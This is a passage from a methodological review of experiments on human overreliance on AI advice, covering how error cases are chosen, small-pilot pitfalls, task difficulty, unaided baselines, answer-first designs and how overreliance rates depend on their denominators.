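The main experiment had 200 participants, all native English speakers with a degree. Each first labelled nine of the 14 error biographies alone, then saw the other five with the AI's wrong prediction, mixed in with 14 biographies on which the AI was right. Zhang and colleagues split the error biographies at random for each participant, so nobody saw the same one twice, and each error biography received about 129 unaided answers and 71 advised answers. In the advised stage, 103 participants saw only the prediction, while 97 also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

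The researchers recalculated the difficulty scores from the new unaided answers and classified the biographies as easy (below 0.25), medium, or hard (above 0.5). They report the results as coefficients of statistical models, which convert to the following percentages. The percentages for easy biographies describe a typical participant, and the average over all participants would be slightly less extreme.

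| | Easy (3 biographies) | Medium (8) | Hard (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's wrong answer: without AI | 4% | 26% | 51% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer: with advice | 21% | 48% | 74% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer: with advice and explanation | 13% | 43% | 77% |
| Right: without AI | 93% | 57% | 34% |
| Right: with advice | 78% | 43% | 18% |
| Right: with advice and explanation | 86% | 49% | 20% |

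Zhang and colleagues conclude that overreliance "increased strongly with decision difficulty", but most of the increase comes from mistakes that people would have made anyway. Among people who saw no explanations, the rate of following wrong advice rose with difficulty from 21% to 74%. The rate at which people working without the AI gave the same wrong answers rose nearly as much, from 4% to 51%. Wrong advice therefore raised agreement with the AI's answer by 17 points on easy biographies and about 22 on the others. Without explanations, it lowered accuracy by about 15 points at every level of difficulty.

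Their conclusion still has some support. Fewer people initially disagreed with the AI on hard biographies, so the same net movement came from a smaller group. The acceptance formula from the previous section, which divides the movement by the share who disagreed, gives a little under a fifth on easy biographies and nearly half on hard ones. People do seem to have yielded to the AI more readily on hard biographies, though the raw follow rate exaggerates the increase.

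The effect of explanations is less certain than the paper's subtitle suggests. According to the subtitle, they reduce overreliance "for Easy Decisions, but Not for Hard Ones". In a model covering all 14 biographies, the effect of explanations on agreement with wrong advice varied with difficulty (p = .039). They seemed to help on easy biographies and perhaps did slight harm on the hardest. Zhang and colleagues then compared each condition with the unaided answers. Advice increased agreement with the AI's mistake at every difficulty level, with or without explanations, but the increase did not differ significantly between the two conditions on easy (p = .141), medium (p = .21) or hard biographies (p = .585). Because both conditions share a baseline, this amounts to comparing them directly, but each comparison uses less data than the model covering all 14 biographies. The effect of explanations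 on accuracy did not vary significantly with difficulty either (p = .118).

The models also account for differences between participants but not for quirks of individual biographies. The easy group has only three biographies, and if the highlights happened to fall on revealing words in one of them, that could produce much of the apparent benefit. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that people can use highlighted words to check a prediction only when they already have a good idea of the answer. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. In an optional survey, 91 participants reported how much they had thought about the wrong predictions, and their answers didn't vary detectably with difficulty or explanations.

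The unaided answers always came first, so practice or tiredness may distort the comparison with them, but this affects both explanation conditions equally.

### Why small pilots mislead

The 51% in the table is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues had tried to remove biographies on which people would make the AI's mistake. On the three hard biographies, the most common answer made up 59%, 56% and 51% of unaided answers. If the AI's answer had not been the most common on any of them, its average share could not have been above 45%, so it must have been the most common on at least one, and probably on two. The researchers recalculated the difficulty scores with the new answers but kept all 14 biographies in the analysis, including any that would now have failed their test.

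Luck alone could explain this. Suppose that 51% of people make the AI's mistake on a biography, 34% get it right, and the rest give other answers. In a group of 12 volunteers, right answers will still outnumber the AI's mistake about one time in five. If several of the 30 biographies are like this, one or two could easily pass by chance.

A stricter rule doesn't help much if the pilot is small. Imagine that researchers keep a case only if at least 9 of 12 people get it right, hoping to find cases with an unaided accuracy of 75% or more. If each person independently has a 60% chance of being right, the chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 9, 10, 11 and 12 right answers:

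0.142 + 0.064 + 0.017 + 0.002 ≈ 0.23.

If a pilot keeps cases that at least 9 of 12 people get right, a case that only 60% of people get right has a 23% chance of passing. If the rule were 75 of 100, the same proportion, that chance would be only about 0.1%. Small pilots also reject good cases. A case that 85% of people get right fails the 12-person test 9% of the time and the 100-person test about 0.3% of the time.

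Selection also makes the remaining cases look easier than they are. Suppose a researcher starts with 100 cases. Without AI advice, people answer 70 of them correctly 60% of the time and the other 30 correctly 90% of the time. If the researcher pilots the cases with 12 people and keeps those that at least 9 answer correctly, about 16 of the harder cases and 29 of the easier ones remain. Average accuracy on these cases was 87% in the pilot, but a new group working without AI will get only about 79% right. This is regression to the mean. Cases with unusually high accuracy in a small sample got there partly by luck, so their accuracy tends to fall in the next sample. A researcher who used 87% as the baseline would wrongly attribute this 8-point drop to the AI's advice.

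For this reason, the fifth step is essential even when the pilot has gone well. This step can go wrong in a similar way if researchers use the main sample's unaided answers both to drop more cases and to set the baseline for those that remain. The distortion is much smaller with 129 answers per case than with 12, and researchers can avoid it by using half of the answers to select cases and the other half to estimate the baseline. They should also fix the cut-off before they look at the answers people gave with AI advice, or they may choose the cases that give the result they hoped for.

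Pilot participants must also resemble the people in the main experiment, and a larger pilot doesn't ensure this. Zhang and colleagues restricted the main experiment to graduates in the United States, Britain and Canada so that participants would know the academic system in the biographies. Someone from elsewhere might distinguish teachers from professors differently. The researchers concede that their pilot volunteers may not have matched the main participants, so it's unclear how much luck and how much a difference in background explain the biographies that got through the pilot.

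Small pilots can be enough when researchers only need to separate easy cases from difficult ones. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed people blurred photographs with a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers scored accuracy by how much of the true face area each person's box covered, and they used two pilots, with 19 and 20 people, to choose easy and difficult images. In the first pilot, accuracy averaged about 92% on easy images and 63% on difficult ones, weighted by the number of images of each kind. In the first main experiment, with 359 people, it was 88% and 62%. The gap shrank only slightly, probably because the researchers needed just two clearly separated groups and because an overlap score contains more information than a right-or-wrong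 score.

These pilots would not work for choosing error cases in a study of overreliance, because the participants saw the AI's box. An image with a misplaced box could count as difficult either because the face was hard to find or because the box drew people away from it. If researchers pick images on which people readily correct a wrong box, they will find little overreliance, because the box has little influence on those images. This problem matters less for Pesenti and colleagues, who studied whether the order of the AI's errors affects people.

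The measure of agreement also needs a baseline. On easy images with a wrong AI box, people's final boxes overlapped the AI's by 14% on average. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face, so someone who found every face perfectly would still have averaged 12.5%, only 1.5 percentage points less.

### Real errors and written ones

Zhang and colleagues used errors that a model had actually made. For their boxes, Pesenti and colleagues instead started with cases that people can solve, then wrote the wrong answers by hand.

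Real AI errors often fall on questions that people also find hard. Shi and colleagues had three people answer each of 3,957 questions alone and took their most common answer. This answer was right on 62.5% of all questions, but on only 36.7% of those that Claude Sonnet got wrong and 36.2% of those that Google's Gemini got wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model was wrong on about 31% of questions, and the majority of lay people were right on a little under a third of those, or 8.9% of all questions.

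At these rates, a researcher who wants 20 real errors that a small committee would catch should expect to screen about 160 to 225 questions. Finding 20 errors that most individuals would reliably catch would take more questions, because two out of three people can easily be right by luck.

Shi and colleagues' results also show what happens when researchers don't screen. Sonnet gave committees three candidate answers with reasons. With this help, committees were right on only 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone. If the comparison is fair, the limits from the previous section imply that the help changed between 16 and 37 in every 100 committee answers from right to wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared the conditions without establishing cause and effect. Also, the answers people saw weren't always the ones the researchers had used to classify the questions.

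A real AI error may come with correct information. In Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Complementarity*, people checked facts with an AI assistant that could show its verdict, its reasoning or the evidence it had found. The researchers compared people's accuracy with an unaided baseline, separately for right and wrong verdicts. Showing only the evidence and search results improved accuracy when the verdict was right and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. But the evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong, so people who relied on it may have been relying on something true. The researchers describe this as a weakness in their measure of overreliance.

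A false claim can also be harder to catch when it comes in convincing prose. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors by language models, found that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could hide factual mistakes. An experimenter who writes a wrong answer without these cues may find less overreliance than the real system would produce.

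Written errors give researchers much more control. They can show the same case with right advice to some people and wrong advice to others, as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the advice. With real errors, the cases the AI gets wrong are usually harder than those it gets right, and people would do worse on them anyway. Researchers can also place written errors inside longer work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think harder about AI-written plans and drafts, and the researchers inserted errors into three of the five tasks.

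Experimenters who write the errors also decide how tempting they are. If they choose an answer that almost nobody would give unaided, such as calling the elementary-school teacher in one of the biographies a surgeon, the unaided match rate will be close to zero. But hardly anyone would follow that advice, so they would learn little about how people respond to believable mistakes. If they choose the most tempting wrong answer, as Shaw and Nave did, many people will give it without the AI's advice. A reasonable compromise is to use wrong answers that a few unaided people give, since those are at least believable.

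An AI that fails on easy cases may not lose people's trust altogether. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by showing 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, not a significant difference (p = .161). The number of failures mattered more, with bids falling from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five.

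This is mildly reassuring for researchers who put errors in easy cases, but bids measure whether people want to use a tool, which may not match whether they accept a particular wrong answer. Participants' general expectations of how much AI would help them did fall more after failures on simple diagrams (p = .036).

Researchers who study a particular system may be unable to choose its errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking court documents with an AI, used the AI's actual mistakes. It counted overreliance only where people with the AI followed a wrong recommendation and people without it had reviewed the same requirement correctly. People with the AI caught most of its mistakes. This approach keeps the errors realistic and excludes mistakes that people would have made without the AI, but it may leave few cases to count. It also needs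 enough unaided reviewers per case to avoid the problems of small pilots.

Researchers could also find errors by asking a model the same question many times. Xu and colleagues collected 20 answers per question from GPT-5-mini to find its usual answer. When a model usually gets a question right, an occasional wrong answer is still a real error in the model's own words, and people may be able to solve the question themselves. Researchers would still have to test whether unaided participants can.

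### Do stronger models leave fewer errors that people can catch?

AI models make few errors of any kind on many established tests. Xu and colleagues dropped a set of short factual questions from their main analysis because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right, which left only three errors among 180 questions. The majority of lay people were right on 81.7% of these questions, so a weaker model might have made plenty of errors that people would catch. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 sets of questions and excluded many, often because models already had nearly perfect scores.

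It is harder to tell whether people can catch a smaller share of the errors that stronger models still make. The share was about 29% for GPT-5-mini and about 36% for Sonnet and Gemini, but the questions were different, so the gap is weak evidence about the models. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI does much better than lay people, which tends to lower the share. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, and required their screening model's accuracy to be below 70%. Neither study compares weaker and stronger models on the same questions.

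The AI errors that people catch are concentrated in certain kinds of task. In Xu and colleagues' data, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. The majority of people beat the AI on only one dataset, which was about hidden motives, and only by 83.3% to 81.7%. Shi and colleagues likewise found that people were right and the AI was wrong in a relatively large share of cases in their tasks on detecting deception by AI systems. Researchers who use only real errors from current models may therefore end up testing overreliance mostly on judgments about deceit, where people may trust their own instincts more than on questions of medicine or law.

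## How easy should the error cases be?

Social psychologists had to choose between easy and hard cases long before anyone studied AI advice. In the best-known experiments on conformity, the wrong answers came from other people. Some cases were so easy that almost nobody got them wrong when answering alone, and others had no evident answer.

Asch (1952) had groups of eight people say aloud which of three lines matched a given line in length. Seven of the eight had met him beforehand and agreed to give the same wrong answer on certain trials. Their errors were large, "of an order not encountered under control conditions". People who judged the lines without such a group got less than 0.7% of these comparisons wrong, while people who faced the group got about 36% wrong. By the limits explained earlier, the group turned between 35.0% and 35.7% of judgments from right to wrong, a far narrower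 range than any of the AI experiments described so far gave.

In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif went to the opposite extreme by putting people in a dark room with a single point of light and asking how far it moved. The light stood still, but a fixed point seems to drift in complete darkness, where people have nothing to measure the movement against. People who judged alone each settled into their own range of estimates, and in groups the estimates drew together. Sherif could measure how far people moved towards one another, but he couldn't count errors that the group had caused, because people didn't know the right answer on their own either. Listening to the others was also sensible, since their estimates were the only outside evidence anyone had.

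Difficulty also affects why people conform. In *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) had confederates give wrong answers in an eyewitness task, and varied how hard the task was and how much people had to gain from being accurate. Stronger incentives made people conform less on the easy version but more on the hard one. The increase on the hard version probably came from people who badly wanted to be right but doubted their own memory, and so treated the others' answers as evidence. Mistakes that people would have made alone are a less likely explanation, because incentives are unlikely to make people worse at recognising a face.

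If someone follows a wrong answer on an easy case, they probably weren't trying hard or cared about something other than accuracy. Some of Asch's participants said afterwards that they had just gone along with the group. If someone follows a wrong answer on a hard case, they may have been trying as hard as they could.

### Room to fall and a reason to follow

Easy cases have two statistical advantages. The first is that they leave more room for accuracy to drop. If only 25% of people get a case right without advice, wrong advice can't lower accuracy by more than 25 points.

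The second is that easy cases produce less noise. Suppose 100 people answer a case alone, another 100 answer it with wrong advice, and the advice lowers accuracy by 20 points. If accuracy falls from 50% to 30%, the standard error of the drop is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points.

If accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, the same formula gives 4.8 points. A researcher using the harder case would need almost twice as many people to measure the drop equally well.

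The drop in accuracy may differ between easy and hard cases. If wrong advice helps nobody, the drop equals the share of people who are right alone multiplied by the share of those people who follow the advice. Making a case easier raises the first share and usually lowers the second. In the biography experiment by Zhang and colleagues, these changes roughly cancelled out, and wrong advice without explanations lowered accuracy by about 15 points at every level of difficulty. In extremely easy cases the drop disappears, because nobody follows advice that two plus two is seven. Asch's participants did follow answers they could see were wrong, but an AI on a screen probably exerts less social pressure than seven people in the same room.

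In a good error case, people usually answer correctly without the AI, but the AI's wrong answer is plausible. Both are possible when the error shows only once someone works through the problem. For example, a wrong total under a long column of figures looks as plausible as the right one, but most people who add the column carefully will find the mistake.

### Obvious at a glance or solvable with effort

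In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with cases of this kind. Participants had to say which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The way through a small maze is easy to see, but a large one takes patient tracing. People can't tell a wrong exit from the right one until they follow the path.

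Six crowdworkers first tried the mazes without the AI. The researchers kept a small maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or large maze only if at least one of them failed. The second rule still allows mazes that most people can solve. If 90% of people can solve a maze, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six will fail. Unaided accuracy in the pilot studies was 83.5% across all sizes. If the three sizes had equal weight and nearly everyone solved the small mazes, people solved about 75% of the medium and large ones.

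Vasconcelos and colleagues count every acceptance of a wrong suggestion as overreliance. They wanted mazes with more than two exits because someone guessing would match a wrong suggestion half the time with two exits, but only 25% of the time with four. However, people working alone weren't guessing. If 25% of their answers on the larger mazes were wrong, and these were spread evenly over the three wrong exits, they would have matched a wrong suggestion only about 8% of the time. If people shown a wrong suggestion on such a maze followed it 50% of the time, the advice would explain most of those matches.

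When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted wrong ones far more often on medium mazes than on small ones. The paper reports a difference of 3.97, apparently in log-odds, which means the odds of accepting were about 50 times higher on medium mazes. If a typical participant accepted 80% of the wrong suggestions on medium mazes, they would have accepted about 7% on small ones.

That makes another of the paper's findings hard to interpret. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. On the largest mazes, the drawn route cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion to about a sixth, but on the small ones it made no detectable difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that an explanation reduces overreliance only when it saves people a lot of effort, and a small maze takes hardly any. This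 may be right, but there was also very little overreliance on small mazes to reduce. Researchers can't tell whether a remedy works when hardly anyone follows the wrong advice without it, and the estimate for small mazes is so imprecise that the drawn route could have cut the odds to a ninth or raised them fivefold.

Wrong advice can also be easy to check on a case that is hard to solve. On the largest mazes, some people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which did not reduce overreliance compared with the suggestion alone. Checking such a list probably takes almost as much work as solving the maze. Another 15 people saw the drawn route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. With that display, the wrong advice was the easiest to reject even though these mazes were the hardest to solve. In the biography experiment, highlighted words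 gave people no such quick way to check the advice, and explanations seemed to help on easy cases, if at all.

In the fourth maze experiment, 114 people worked on the largest mazes, earning 1 cent per right answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, whereas Baron and colleagues found that incentives increased conformity on their hard eyewitness task. A likely reason is that the maze stays on the screen, so people who try harder can solve it, while an eyewitness can't look again. Researchers studying overreliance want cases like the maze, where effort leads to the right answer.

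Researchers can tell an obvious case from a laborious one by recording how long people take to solve it without the AI. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them, because with enough time, 95% of people might solve both a small maze and a larger one. Researchers should also keep the time limit and pay the same with and without the AI, because both strongly affect accuracy on laborious cases.

### The argument for hard questions

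*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students that deliberately used fairly hard questions. Two used Raven puzzles, in which people pick the missing picture in a grid from eight options. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers chose hard questions because students who could solve most of them straight away would have had little reason to look at the AI's help. They also wanted to avoid ceiling effects, where people already do so well that no help can make a visible difference. For the second Raven experiment, they considered puzzles that most participants in the first had got wrong, along with other hard ones.

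There are good reasons to use difficult questions. People often turn to an AI for help with things they find difficult, and researchers trying to find the most effective kind of help need questions that people can't already answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, looked for difficult questions but excluded those that only test whether someone knows a fact. They wanted questions that ordinary people could reason about, even if their reasoning led to the wrong answer.

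Even so, only 36.0% of people's first answers to the two LSAT questions in that study were right, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then showed people right or wrong advice at random, so roughly 64% of those who saw wrong advice had already answered wrong. Bo and colleagues still count it as over-reliance when someone switches from one wrong answer to the AI's wrong answer. They reason that the advice didn't help, and that the person would have learned more by working on the question. But the advice didn't cause the error in these cases, because the person was already wrong.

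Cohen and colleagues report how often people "recovered" from an AI error, meaning that they rejected the AI's answer and found the right one. The recovery rate and the follow rate need not add up to 100%, because people can reject the AI's answer and choose a different wrong one. In the second Raven experiment, a separate group of 20 people worked without the AI, but nobody in the LSAT experiment did.

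| Experiment and type of help | Right without AI, all questions | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raven, AI's answer and written explanation | 24.6% | 16.2% |
| Raven, AI's answer and probabilities | 24.6% | 37.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | No unaided group | 27.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer and written explanation | No unaided group | 47.5% |

A recovery rate of 16.2% is less bad than it looks, because people without the AI got only 24.6% of the puzzles right. If unaided people would have done equally well on the puzzles that the AI got wrong, its advice led to errors on between 8% and 25% of these trials. People who saw probabilities did better on the AI's errors than the unaided group did overall, but the wrong advice probably didn't help them. The groups saw different sets of puzzles, because the researchers chose ten for each type of help so that the AI would be right on six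 and wrong on four. The AI's errors in one set may have been easier for people than those in another. The differences in recovery between the types of help were also not statistically significant (p = .055).

The LSAT results are better suited to comparing types of help. All four groups had the same AI, and the researchers assigned people at random, so this is good evidence that the AI's written explanations helped people recover from its errors. Cohen and colleagues also argue that "substantial error masking remained", because people with these explanations still failed to correct more than half of the errors. This doesn't follow without an unaided group for comparison. If the students would have got 36% right alone, as people did in the study by Bo and colleagues, then the 47.5% they got right with explanations would be an improvement. The questions and participants were different, so 36%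 is only an illustration, but the published figures can't rule it out.

The first Raven experiment allows a stronger conclusion because its 27 participants answered each puzzle before they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw it, but these figures combine trials with right and wrong advice. The appendix covers 206 trials on which participants initially disagreed with the AI. Its percentages imply that the AI was wrong on 98 of these, and participants ended up right on 34% of the 98.

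The overall accuracy figures seem to come from the same 206 trials, since the figures in the appendix combine to 50.0% accuracy after people saw the AI's answer, almost exactly the reported 49.8%. If so, people were right at first on about 76 trials (37.0% of 206). All 76 must be among the 98 where the AI was wrong, because anyone who disagrees with a right answer is wrong. Accuracy on those 98 trials therefore fell from about 78% to 34%, which means people gave up more than half of their right answers after seeing wrong advice.

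So researchers can find strong evidence of overreliance with hard questions if they know whose first answers were right. This is inefficient, since about 130 of the 206 trials began with a wrong answer. Laborious but solvable cases, such as the larger mazes, avoid much of this waste while still giving people a reason to use the AI.

### What easy errors do to later answers

When an AI gets an easy case wrong, people may decide it is incompetent and follow it less on later cases. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that people rated a predictive model as less accurate when its mistakes came on tasks labelled easy rather than difficult or impossible.

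The diagram experiment in the previous section tested this idea, and its null result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Bids were about a cent lower when the failures had been on simple diagrams rather than complex ones, with a standard error of about a cent, so the true difference could be as large as 3 cents. That would lower bids as much as two additional failures did, which was by 2 to 3 cents.

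Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to be more damaging because they would make the tool seem less predictable. They now suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. In their experiment, failures on the simplest diagrams formed about as clear a pattern as failures on the most complex ones.

Participants in the diagram experiment saw every failure, but in many overreliance experiments people learn that the AI is wrong only if they catch the mistake themselves. They will catch more mistakes on easy cases. Someone given six errors on easy cases may notice five, while someone given six on hard cases may notice only one. The AI will then seem less reliable to the first person, even though it made the same number of errors. Since bids in the diagram experiment fell as the number of visible failures rose, the number of errors people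 notice could matter more than whether an error on an easy case lowers trust more than one on a hard case.

When an experiment gives easy cases to one group and hard cases to another, a lower follow rate in the easy group could be due to the cases themselves or to distrust of the AI built up during the experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving the same people small and medium mazes, so that any distrust affected both, although a separate group did the largest ones. Researchers can also use few error cases, put them in random order, and check whether people follow the AI less often on later errors than on the first.

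### Probe questions for identifying people who overrely

Easy errors can also help researchers identify people prone to overreliance. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested "probe questions", on which they deliberately showed people a wrong AI recommendation. Participants played doctors who had 20 minutes to treat as many sick aliens as possible. For each alien, they had to solve a logic puzzle, based on its symptoms and rules, to choose one medicine. Easy puzzles took less thought than hard ones but looked similar, with about as many lines of text, so people couldn't tell at a glance that the AI was wrong.

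The researchers expected easy probes to work better because almost everyone is inclined to follow the AI on hard questions. Suppose overreliant people follow wrong advice 80% of the time on easy questions and 90% on hard ones, while everyone else follows it 10% and 60% of the time. Overreliant people are then eight times as likely as others to follow wrong advice on an easy question, but only 1.5 times as likely on a hard one.

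In the first experiment, 147 people got a probe on every fourth question during the first ten minutes, starting with the third. Each person's probes were all easy or all hard, and the AI's recommendation always appeared either before or after their initial answer. The researchers divided participants into two equal groups, "overreliers" and "not-overreliers", according to how often they had accepted bad recommendations in those ten minutes. Easy probes predicted a person's group better than hard ones (p = .015 after two probes). The timing of the recommendation made no significant difference (p = .45), but easy probes with the recommendation afterwards predicted slightly better than the other three combinations. With two probes, the researchers could classify people with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Adding response times and personality scores didn't improve this.

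The 92% is probably too optimistic, because answers to the probes also counted towards the score they were supposed to predict. On average, people reached their second probe after six minutes and their third after eight, so most saw about three in the first half. The other questions probably added two or three more bad recommendations per person, so two probes would make up about a third of the score. If the 92% refers only to people who got the best kind of probe, it is also based on only about 37 people.

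Swaroop and colleagues' overreliance score counts both accepting a medicine that doesn't work and accepting one that works but isn't the best available. In the second half of the experiment, the not-overreliers accepted 58% of the second-best recommendations and 22% of the wrong ones. Many of them were apparently checking only that the AI's medicine worked, which is reasonable under time pressure.

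Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that they don't subtract the unaided match rate. They argue that it should be about the same for everyone, and that people would rarely pick a randomly chosen wrong medicine on their own. This is convincing for medicines that don't work, but less convincing for the second-best medicine. People can easily pick that one unaided if they stop at the first medicine that works, and some people are more likely to stop early than others.

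The second experiment provides better evidence that the probes work. The researchers classified 526 people after two easy probes, then measured their accuracy on later questions. Among people who always saw the AI's recommendation first, those classified as overreliers were 3 points less accurate than the AI, while the rest were 9 points more accurate. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had already used the same kind of puzzle in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* and found that overreliance in the first half of a session predicted overreliance in the second.

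Both results could partly reflect ability. Someone who is bad at logic puzzles may accept a wrong medicine because they can't tell it is wrong, and they will also do worse on later questions. In the second experiment, people saw the wrong recommendation only after giving their own answer, so the researchers could have separated overreliance from low ability by counting as overreliers only people who found the right medicine and then switched to the wrong one.

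## Should people answer before they see the advice?

A separate group working without the AI shows how many people would have been right alone, but not which ones. In an answer-first design, each person answers the case, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer, so researchers can see who switches from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. In an advice-first design, such as the used-car study, people see the advice from the start, so researchers can't tell who changed their mind.

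### Keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones

Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on the answer-first design:

- Relative self-reliance covers trials on which a person is right at first and then gets wrong advice. It is the share of these on which they keep their answer.
- Relative AI reliance covers trials on which a person is wrong at first and then gets right advice. It is the share of these on which they change to the right answer.

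If 50 people start with the right answer, see wrong advice, and 40 of them keep their answer, relative self-reliance is 80%. The other 20% made errors caused by the advice. Researchers need both relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance because either one is easy to maximise alone. Someone who never changes an answer has a relative self-reliance of 100% and a relative AI reliance of 0%, and someone who always takes the AI's answer has the reverse.

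*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both measures with 249 people who answered four-option logic questions. The AI was wrong on two of the six questions in each batch, which is very few for measuring each person's relative self-reliance. Someone whose first answers to both were right can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, and someone who got both wrong at first has no score, because they had no right answer to keep. Scoring such people as zero would make low ability look like overreliance.

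He and colleagues compared people who had underestimated their own score on the first batch with people who had overestimated it. After a tutorial that showed people their mistakes, average relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 30% among the 37 underestimators and rose from 29% to 52% among the 50 overestimators. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. But regression to the mean could explain much of the change. People who happened to resist wrong advice in the first batch got more questions right, which made them more likely to have underestimated their score. Their relative self-reliance would probably have fallen on a new batch even without a tutorial. Regression to the mean doesn't explain why the underestimators ended up below the overestimators, but with so few wrong-advice questions, that may be partly due to chance.

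*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* included far more cases of wrong advice. Its 46 participants diagnosed 120 imaginary patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and the advice was wrong for half of the patients. A model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease gave the advice for 60 patients, and a model trained mostly on dengue cases gave it for the other 60.

| Average across participants | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
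|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |

People kept more of their right answers with the dengue-heavy model, but they also ignored it nearly every time its advice could have corrected a wrong answer. They may have noticed that it predicted dengue too often and stopped relying on it.

The first answers in this experiment were not fully independent of the AI. As people worked with the dengue-heavy model, they increasingly chose dengue before seeing its advice on each case. If someone has learned from the AI to expect dengue, answers "dengue" for a patient with a cold, and then receives the same wrong advice from the AI, relative self-reliance leaves the trial out, even though the AI's advice on earlier trials may have caused the error. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing first answers early and late in the session, or with answers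 from people who never use the AI.

### What to divide by

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran an experiment in which the same answers give very different rates depending on the denominator. The 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. They could answer only "match" or "mismatch", so anyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction was right. The predictions came from a real face-recognition model and were right for 92.5% of the pairs.

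Each person judged three blocks of 40 pairs of faces. One block had no advice, and one showed the AI's prediction beside the faces from the start. In the third, people answered first and saw the prediction only if it differed from their answer, which they could then change. The AI was wrong on three pairs per block, or 258 trials per block across all participants.

In the answer-first block, 74.42% of first answers on these trials contradicted the AI, and people kept 83.85% of those answers. These percentages imply the following counts:

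- On 66 trials (25.6%), the first answer already matched the AI's wrong prediction.
- On 161 trials (62.4%), people contradicted the AI and kept their right answer.
- On 31 trials (12.0%), people contradicted the AI and then switched to its wrong answer.

People therefore ended up giving the same answer as the wrong AI on 97 trials, or 37.6%. Only 31 of those answers, about a third, came after any advice. On the other 66 trials, people never saw the AI's prediction.

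| Calculation | Counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All agreement with wrong predictions ÷ all wrong-prediction trials | 97 ÷ 258 | 37.6% |
| Switches from right to wrong ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 31 ÷ 192 | 16.1% |
| Switches from right to wrong ÷ all wrong-prediction trials | 31 ÷ 258 | 12.0% |
| Switches from right to wrong ÷ all trials on which the person and the AI disagreed | 31 ÷ 530 | 5.8% |
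| Switches from right to wrong ÷ all trials in the block | 31 ÷ 3,440 | 0.9% |
| Switches in either direction ÷ all trials on which the person and the AI disagreed | 231 ÷ 530 | 43.6% |

The 16.1% is 100% minus relative self-reliance, which is the chance that someone with the right answer gives it up. The 12.0% is the accuracy people lost on the cases the AI got wrong. Both are useful, but they differ more when cases are hard. If only 20% of first answers had been right and people had still given up 16.1% of them, the loss would have been about 3% of the trials where the AI was wrong.

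The two rates below those, 5.8% and 0.9%, depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The 5.8% follows the formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review. Kokje and colleagues report the 0.9% as overreliance in this block. If the AI had been wrong twice as often and people had responded in the same way, the 0.9% would have doubled.

The 43.6% is what He and colleagues call the switch fraction. It counts the 31 harmful switches together with 200 helpful ones, in which people dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one. People had 338 chances to make such a correction, so relative AI reliance was 59%. An experimenter could raise the switch fraction just by using a more accurate AI.

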